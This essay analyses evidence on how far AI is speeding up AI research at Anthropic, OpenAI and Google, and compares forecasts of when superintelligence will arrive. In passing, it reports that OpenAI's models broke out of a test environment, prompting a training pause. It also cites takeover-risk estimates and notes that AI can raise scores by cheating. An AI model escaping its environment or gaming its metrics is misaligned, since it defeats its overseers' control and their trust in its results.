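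Anthropic's earlier public statements had left out some of that doubt. Brinsa recounts that in August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about this level. Progress meets it when it is twice as fast overall as the company's best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already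 have crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to a labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

She gives her answer as a labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. A tenfold uplift is equivalent to everyone at the company thinking, talking and typing ten times as fast. That helps far more than having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

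Her calculation has three steps.

**Only software speeds up.** Cotra measures progress by effective compute. If training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms, which Anthropic sometimes calls "compute multipliers", have to supply all of the extra progress. Let $x$ be the overall speed-up and $s$ the share of ordinary progress that came from software. Software must then improve

$$m = 1 + \frac{x - 1}{s}$$

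times as fast as before. With $x = 2$, this is 3 if software supplied half of ordinary progress and 2.5 if it supplied two thirds. Cotra's estimate is also about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. With compute fixed, research output then grows with the square root of labour, so multiplying output by $m$ takes $m^2$ times as much labour. An $m$ of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

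Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring and compute growth used to offset this, but only at the old pace, so the uplift has to keep growing to keep progress at double speed. Cotra estimates that after several months of acceleration, the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

The table changes one assumption at a time in the first two steps. Unless noted otherwise, each row assumes that overall progress has doubled, that software supplied between half and two thirds of ordinary progress, and that AI supplied all of the extra progress.

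| Changed assumption | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5–3 | 6–9 |
| AI supplies 80% of the extra progress | 2.2–2.6 | 5–7 |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 4–5 | 16–25 |
| Labour has 55% of the weight in research | 2.5–3 | 5–7 |
| Labour has a third of the weight | 2.5–3 | 16–27 |

The overall speed-up is the most important of these inputs, and METR's range for it is wide. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 2 cuts the uplift to about three, which many users of coding agents would find unremarkable. The weight on labour matters almost as much. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assume, Cotra's method gives an uplift so large that it casts doubt on the doubling.

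The third step is even more sensitive. The core equation from growth models shows how fast the uplift must rise to keep software improving at 2.5 times its old pace. This assumes that software efficiency used to triple each year and that experiment compute still grows at its old rate. The parameter $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if $\beta = 0.5$ | Uplift needed if $\beta = 1$ |
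|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 9 | 14 |
| 6 months | 14 | 33 |
| 12 months | 33 | 169 |

Cotra's estimate of 10 is therefore consistent with about three months of fully accelerated progress if $\beta$ is 0.5. Nobody reports an uplift of 169, so if $\beta$ is close to 1, AI labour can't have kept Anthropic at double speed for the whole year. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025.

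Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The main reply comes from her own arithmetic, in which just holding the doubled pace for another year would require the uplift to rise about fivefold if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 27-fold if $\beta$ is 1. Whether AI can improve that quickly again depends on the returns to research, which METR's assessment doesn't settle.

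### Code counts and self-reports

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Respondents may also have been thinking about speed more than value. METR (2026) asked technical workers about both in its survey early in the year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, well above the 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. The two differ because people use AI for many tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

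An earlier survey at Anthropic put the median gain in output at fourfold in March. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that staff would value having AI as much as having four times as many working hours without it, and considered an effect that large very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answers and framing.

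If the survey figures are too high by a constant factor, they can still be used to estimate growth. A rise from 4 to 12 in seven months would be about 6.6-fold over a year, enough to sustain double speed if $\beta$ is 0.5 but far too little if $\beta$ is 1. However, the two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the growth rate is only a little more trustworthy than the levels.

Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026) estimates what this increase might mean for research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI doesn't help with the other half, a Cobb-Douglas function gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}$, about 2.8.

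Kwa's estimate barely depends on how well coding can replace other work, staying between about 2.75 and 3.07 over the range he considers plausible. If coding replaces other work poorly, eight times as much code must mean that AI made coding enormously faster and freed a lot of time. If it replaces other work well, researchers must have moved most of their time into coding, and the gain per hour was smaller.

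The estimated uplift depends heavily on whether a line of code is still worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy and AI helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. If AI also makes people 1.3 times as fast at everything else, his figure of 2.8 rises to 3.2.

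Kwa's estimate can be reconciled with METR's. If labour has 55% of the weight in research, an uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 makes software progress about 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. With software supplying between half and two thirds of ordinary progress, overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure for all developers. Kwa's data also come from the spring. Code per person at Anthropic had risen from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 and then 8 times in three successive quarters, so the uplift was probably higher in October.

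### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI publishes much more than Anthropic about what its agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

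In November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which compares how often agents in March and in October completed delegated tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates in the first two rows of the table below. The other rows are rough estimates from fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, with 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes as the typical task lengths.

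| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, so something other than length was causing many of the failures. According to the October curve, an agent would finish a three-day task unaided about one time in six, so the "intern" can do such work, but not reliably.

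Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If agents did only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from half of their tasks to three quarters, their overall success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't reflect better AI alone. It could overstate or understate the improvement, since people also give harder tasks to agents they trust.

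Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the September report, shows that the median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from nothing in early January to $601 in mid-August. By October the median was $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day.

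However, researchers' use of AI is a poor guide to progress. The steepest rise in use began in late July, when Willison (2026) guesses that staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was deliberately holding back part of its development at the time. From 20 July to 6 August, it suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models due for release, after its models had broken out of a test environment.

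OpenAI also estimates that its agents do about three days of work for each day its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If every agent day were worth as much as a human day, total labour would be four times what people supply alone. The real gain must be smaller, because much of the agents' work is worth less than the researchers' and adding workers helps less than making existing workers faster.

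The researchers' accounts suggest an even smaller gain. OpenAI asked the researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. A team that would be equally happy with AI and 60% of its people or with all of its people and no AI has an uplift of about 1.7. With an uplift of 10, it should be willing to give up 90% of its headcount. If labour and compute matter equally, the answer about compute implies an uplift of about 1.4.

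People are bad at answering hypothetical questions like this, and few would want to lose their colleagues. Some may also have imagined falling back on older agents, which would leave those agents' existing contribution out of their answers. Even so, the sixfold difference between these answers and Cotra's estimate is hard to explain by reluctance alone.

### Google's assessment

Google reports less acceleration than Anthropic does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Gains on particular tasks could still be large, because speeding up a step that accounts for a tenth of the total time can make the whole process at most a ninth faster.

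Google's data also allow an estimate of how long a task its model can handle. Naam compares benchmark extrapolations with both companies' internal horizons, and his ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation above. The two companies' figures are similar even though their models and staff are different.

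### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Naam argues that the charts behind forecasts of imminent superintelligence badly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR hasn't published horizons for every model, so he uses ECI scores to estimate each model's horizon on METR's tasks. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

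He attributes this to benchmarks selecting for tidy work that software can score. If AI research depends on messier tasks, progress towards automating it is slower than METR's chart suggests, and the intermediate period could last years longer.

Naam records three objections to this.

One is that ECI may not be the right basis for the comparison. A better measure would narrow the gap but not close it. His reconstruction puts the best models at 26.7 hours at the start of September, while Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours only at 50% success. With a curve as steep as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours. That is still about 25 times OpenAI's twelve minutes, and the comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't use ECI at all.

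Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, which would explain why it reports a large speed-up while its rivals' agents struggle. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Naam partly answers this objection by comparing OpenAI's horizon with two others. The ratio is 133 when he uses the best model from any company and 33 when he uses the estimate for OpenAI's own model. Another company's lead can explain the difference between those ratios, but not the 33. Naam also says Anthropic hasn't released data detailed enough for a similar comparison.

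The third objection is that some tasks in the companies' records may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to use a file it can't open. A few such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that makes the measured 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter than it would be on feasible tasks, while the 50% horizon is only about 1.5 times shorter. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

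This is the strongest of the three, and it suggests that Naam's choice of 80% makes the gap look larger than it is. At 50%, METR's best measurement, 27 hours, is about twelve times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data. But a constant share of impossible tasks shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, so it can't explain why the gap is widening. The gap would widen only if a growing share of the tasks researchers hand over were impossible, or if the agents were improving at long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones.

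### How both pictures could be right

A company can benefit a great deal from agents that often fail, because its researchers can keep the successful work and redo the rest. Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take her three hours, and spends 15 minutes per task writing instructions and checking the result. If the agents complete 46% of the tasks, she spends about 19 hours instead of 30, which makes her 1.6 times as fast. For monitoring work, where agents succeed 79% of the time, she spends about 9 hours and is 3.4 times as fast. Neither figure includes the benefit of being able to try ideas that once weren't worth a day's programming.

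Short unaided horizons are therefore compatible with a real speed-up, but a tenfold uplift is hard to reconcile with them. The estimates agree best if AI has multiplied labour by about three and overall progress by about 1.4. Kwa's calculation from Anthropic's code points to this range, METR's figure for all developers requires it, and OpenAI's estimate of agent labour is consistent with it. The main evidence for a larger effect is AECI's own trend, the Slack polls, and whatever was redacted. METR's staff saw the redacted evidence and most of them still settled on a doubling, which is a good reason not to rule one out.

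The same data also fit a division of labour in which AI handles execution and people handle judgement. In that case, the speed-up would grow until execution took almost no time and then level off, however well agents wrote code. This is consistent with Anthropic's April statement that its gains were concentrated more in engineering than in research judgement, and with OpenAI's remark that people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. But Anthropic's staff told METR about early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, so the division may not last.

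### Which data would settle it

The most useful comparison would be between Anthropic and OpenAI on the same measure. If Anthropic published how often its agents complete delegated tasks of two to four hours, outsiders could see whether it is really ahead. A success rate near 46% would mean that its larger speed-up comes from something other than more capable agents, or that the index overstates the speed-up. OpenAI's November report includes its own version of ECI, so the two companies could also be compared on that measure.

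Records of delegated work would be more informative if the tasks stayed fixed. A company could save a random sample of several hundred real requests from one month, with the original files and instructions, and give them to each new model. Changes in what researchers delegate would then not affect the trend. If people who didn't know the projects also tried the tasks, their failures would show how many were impossible or too vaguely described.

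A company could measure AI's effect on its overall research progress by randomly choosing some teams to go without its newest model for a month, then comparing how much each team improved training efficiency with the same compute. METR's trials with outside developers failed partly because people refused to give up AI, but an employer could require it. Those teams would work more slowly for the month, which a company in a close race may be unwilling to accept.

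Anthropic already has much of the remaining evidence, including the reasons for METR's 80% and the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena this evidence. Legislators could then read the full assessment without revealing the details that Anthropic wants to keep from its rivals.

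## What forecasters and experts expect

METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters had brought forward their dates for superintelligence, one from most of a decade away to 2030 at the latest. Nearly all of these forecasts are about when a milestone will arrive, and few address how long superintelligence will take after AGI. That is a separate question, because if both milestones come five years sooner, the period between them stays the same.

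Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are currently more useful than usual for estimating how long the period between AGI and superintelligence will last. If the best models are already at about the level of the median person, or will be within months, the period is starting about now, and the date of superintelligence nearly determines its length. Someone who thinks AGI is still years away has to estimate the gap separately.

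### The AI Futures Project before November

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, it reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder, an AI that takes over coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. These forecasts did not cover how soon stronger AI would follow.

In August the AI Futures Project added two new ways of dating the Automated Coder, because it no longer trusted METR's time horizon as its only guide. One extrapolates revenue, which at the leading AI company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. If $u$ is the uplift, then $u-1$ is the part that AI adds, and the method assumes that this part doubles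 every $d$ months. The time left until an Automated Coder is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median settings were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. The part of the uplift above 1 then has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. If the uplift in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date slips to the spring of 2030. Even a very large error about today's uplift therefore delays the milestone by only two years, as long as the doubling time is right.

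All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident in it. Their agreement is fairly weak support, because he guessed the parameters for all three and all three extrapolate from the same few years of progress. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift settings.

The August update also contains one of the few explicit treatments of the gap. In it, the project's Brendan Halstead considers the time from an Automated Coder to TED-AI. The group's model leaves out AI speeding up chip design and production, and he thinks this speedup would make gaps of five years or more quite unlikely. He therefore randomly capped each simulation's gap at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. The caps halve the model's probability of a gap longer than five years and cut its probability of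 one longer than ten years by three quarters. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum gap of six months, in case real research has slow steps that the model lacks.

The whole group made another change that slows takeoff. In the new version of the forecasting model, a software improvement has no effect until a company trains an AI with it. This is close to Ord's point about generation time, and it makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

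Halstead was also less sure than the model that the Automated Coder would come soon. The model gave it a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. He was one of three people behind a forecast known for its boldness, but in August he still saw a one-in-five chance that AI would not fully take over coding before 2035, even if companies went as fast as they could.

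### The November update

Lifland and colleagues revised all this on 10 November. From METR's report, they estimate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive set of model runs, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

All of the authors now expect an SAR in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A reader commenting on the August update on the AI Futures Project's blog put Kokotajlo's figure for roughly the same event at 23%. These forecasts again assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

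They reached the SAR date in several ways.

| Method | What it extrapolates or assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent faster pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
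| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress that runs away without new hardware | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Much of the disagreement arises because only some methods let automation speed up further automation. The labour-uplift extrapolation leaves this effect out and gives the latest date. The filtered model includes it and also tends to start from a stronger position, since in its median surviving simulation AI already matched the median researcher's taste in September 2026. When the group also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later, because the typical simulation that reaches 1.7 in November starts below 1.2 in May and so rises faster.

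The filter treats METR's estimate as exact, which makes the February date hard to believe. As an invented example, suppose the model was right to give a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were much smaller. A reported doubling should then raise the probability of a real speed-up from 4% to 20%. If the 10% were 2%, the probability would rise to 56%. The group could reasonably reply that a model which gave 4% to something that now seems to have happened is probably wrong, so nobody should rely on the 4%. But that is also a reason not to rely on the same model's account of what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and came to no strong conclusions.

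The six methods are also far from independent, because most of them draw on data from a single company. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and so gains from appearing to accelerate. The essay still argues that a crude form of self-improvement has already begun.

The forecasts imply a very short gap between an SAR and TED-AI. Suppose someone gives a 75% chance that an SAR arrives in 2027 and a 50% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. TED-AI has to be good at AI research too, so it shouldn't come before an SAR. TED-AI must therefore arrive by the end of 2027 in two thirds of the cases where an SAR arrives that year, which makes the typical gap a few months. Adding the time since AI reached the level of the median person suggests an intermediate period of perhaps one to three years. But the forecasts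 also leave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the start of 2028.

### Other forecasts from November

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He means AI that is much better than people at almost everything, and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than 1%.

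Under Christiano's forecast, the period could last into the 2030s but probably won't. If the chance of reaching superintelligence stayed at one in three every year, the probability that it still didn't exist in November 2030 would be $(2/3)^4$, or about 20%. The yearly chance could rise as AI speeds up research, or fall because a year or two without superintelligence would be evidence of an unforeseen obstacle.

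Patel changed his mind more than any of the others. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He calls this superintelligence, although it is close to TED-AI. He thinks AI that matches the best people at AI research is at most a couple of years away.

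In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current systems are worse than people at almost everything because they can't learn on the job. Unusually, he expects AI to master AI research while it still has this weakness. AI systems would then make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that progress would produce broad human-like ability. In this account, AGI arrives after an intelligence explosion has begun, and the period between AGI and superintelligence might last only months. Nearly all the years of uneven but useful AI would come before AGI. Someone who counts today's models as AGI could accept the same dates and say the period lasts four years.

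Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027, putting the chance of an SAR that year a little below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed at the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks many of them should have updated months earlier on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, and that November's shift was large partly because they hadn't. Like the AI Futures Project, he expects an SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI or superintelligence. His dates would be later if companies or governments agreed to hold back.

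### The sceptics

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has given the clearest forecast that points towards a long period. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo compared their probabilities for a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself through many orders of magnitude without new hardware or much new data. Erdil puts the probability within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's estimate is low because he thinks the evidence for such a long run of self-improvement is thin. His median date for full automation is 2040.

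He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. AI with those skills would be near or past AGI in the median-person sense. If full automation takes until 2040, the intermediate period could last more than a decade. However, full automation presumably includes physical work, so AI could beat large groups of experts at mental work some years earlier.

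Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than the dates 2040 and 2027 suggest. A probability of 50% means odds four to nine times as high as a probability of 10–20% does. One strong piece of evidence, such as METR's unpublished reasons for attributing most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, could close a gap of that size. Kokotajlo also accepts that full automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029.

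Ramez Naam, another sceptic, set out his doubts about recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. His later comparison of benchmark trends with companies' own records supports his position.

METR's simpler model, published in February, falls between the two camps, with a median of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research. The table compares the main forecasts from November.

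| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three by November 2027 | Yes |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | Not stated |
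| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Yes |
| Erdil | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years | Not stated |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | Not stated |

### Whether AI research can be checked

Forecasters who give early dates mostly agree that AI improves fastest where a computer can check its work, that AI research is largely work of this kind, and that once AI is superhuman at research, it will soon fix its other weaknesses. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research is fully automated. These forecasts lose most of their support if AI research is not largely work that a computer can check.

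Cindy Wu criticized Patel's claim that AI will automate the production of data in a reply to his essay. She argues that improving a score is easy to automate, but somebody has to define a score that is worth improving and that AI can't raise by cheating. She thinks that turning vague ideas into measurable goals is most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel skips it.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. The simplest is how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is what the first stage of training optimises. Others are how fast an AI learns an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements found on narrow tests tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer to translate languages, but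 it also works for images.

Patel cites a study that he helped pay for, which cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, or perhaps $100,000. It compared how much better training data and better model designs had contributed to progress from 2019 to 2026, and data explained more of it. The data had improved mainly because of better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without being experts in other subjects, so Patel expects automated researchers to be able to do it too.

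This is a good answer for the first stage of training. It's weaker for abilities such as choosing research directions or running a business over several years, where no quick test exists and predicting text better may not help enough. METR's evaluation-design task tests the skill that Wu describes, and its results suggest that AI can't yet set good goals for AI research by itself but is getting closer. People can also keep setting the goals for a while, which would slow the loop without stopping it.

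### Surveys of researchers

Large surveys give much later dates than the forecasters above. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They gave unaided machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continued undisrupted. When asked separately when machines could do every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

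An AI that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69 years between these answers are mostly an effect of wording. Respondents may think of nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation" and of something more abstract when asked about "every task". People who give answers this inconsistent can't have a firm view of the date, so the survey's figure is useful mainly for how it changes over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier. Some of that change could come from a different sample, because AI Impacts recruited from six leading publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022. The date for every task is also the only one from these surveys that anyone could reasonably compare with a forecast of TED-AI, which is the easier milestone because it covers only mental work.

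The results also depend on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Suppose half of a group gives some milestone a 90% chance by 2035 and the other half gives it 10%. Averaging the probabilities produces 50%, which nobody in the group believes. As of December 2026, expert opinion on the intermediate period looks similarly divided, so an average of, say, six years could be a length that hardly anyone expects.

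Researchers rarely ask experts about the gap between AGI and superintelligence, but one survey in 2012 and 2013 asked four groups of them. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. These answers show that a gap of decades used to be a mainstream expectation, but they are now only of historical interest because they predate the transformer and any data on AI that speeds up AI research.

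### How well forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with about 18 months of results and finds that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated the speed of progress, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic.

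Some of the data come from the LEAP panel, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute that collects predictions from experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and his forecasts on the two benchmarks in the table were more bullish than most.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
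| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
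| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences, a more recent sample than AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The researchers' forecast was off by 28 years, as the event happened in under two. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

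These six misses are striking, but they shouldn't count as separate failures. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says many of his own forecasts split the difference between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did this would have underestimated progress on almost every question for the same reason. He had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

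He suggests a rule that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months from December 2026. If the same ratio held, the system would arrive between March 2028 and September 2030. That is a large extrapolation from predictions about much nearer events, but it gives some idea of how a fairly good record still leaves room for a delay of years.

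The forecasts in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) have also held up well. The scenario treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with median estimates somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%, and by August the group's range was 70–90%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

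### What the records can show about the length of the period

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because it hasn't happened yet. The scored questions cover benchmarks, revenue and use over a year or two. If forecasters underestimate those, AGI will probably arrive sooner than they expect, and the intermediate period will start earlier. Whether the period will also be shorter depends on whether progress stays fast in the areas where AI is weakest, which few of the questions cover.

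Some evidence suggests that forecasts are more accurate in areas where progress is slower. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. The pattern is similar for real work inside AI companies. On METR's tests, the 80% horizon passed three hours in April, whereas OpenAI's records from October imply a horizon of about 15 minutes on the tasks its researchers delegate. Someone who had predicted slow progress in 2025 would have been wrong about the tests but fairly accurate about the work in OpenAI's records. A long period between AGI and superintelligence requires this combination of rapid gains in checkable work and slow gains elsewhere, so forecasters' errors on mathematics and coding are not strong evidence against one.

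In August the AI Futures Project's models gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that, if METR is right, had happened by November. The forecast was too slow even with Kokotajlo's settings. Because it was about the feedback loop itself, it deserves more weight than any benchmark score in estimating how long the period will last. But it is a single observation, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would have been much closer to the models' forecast.

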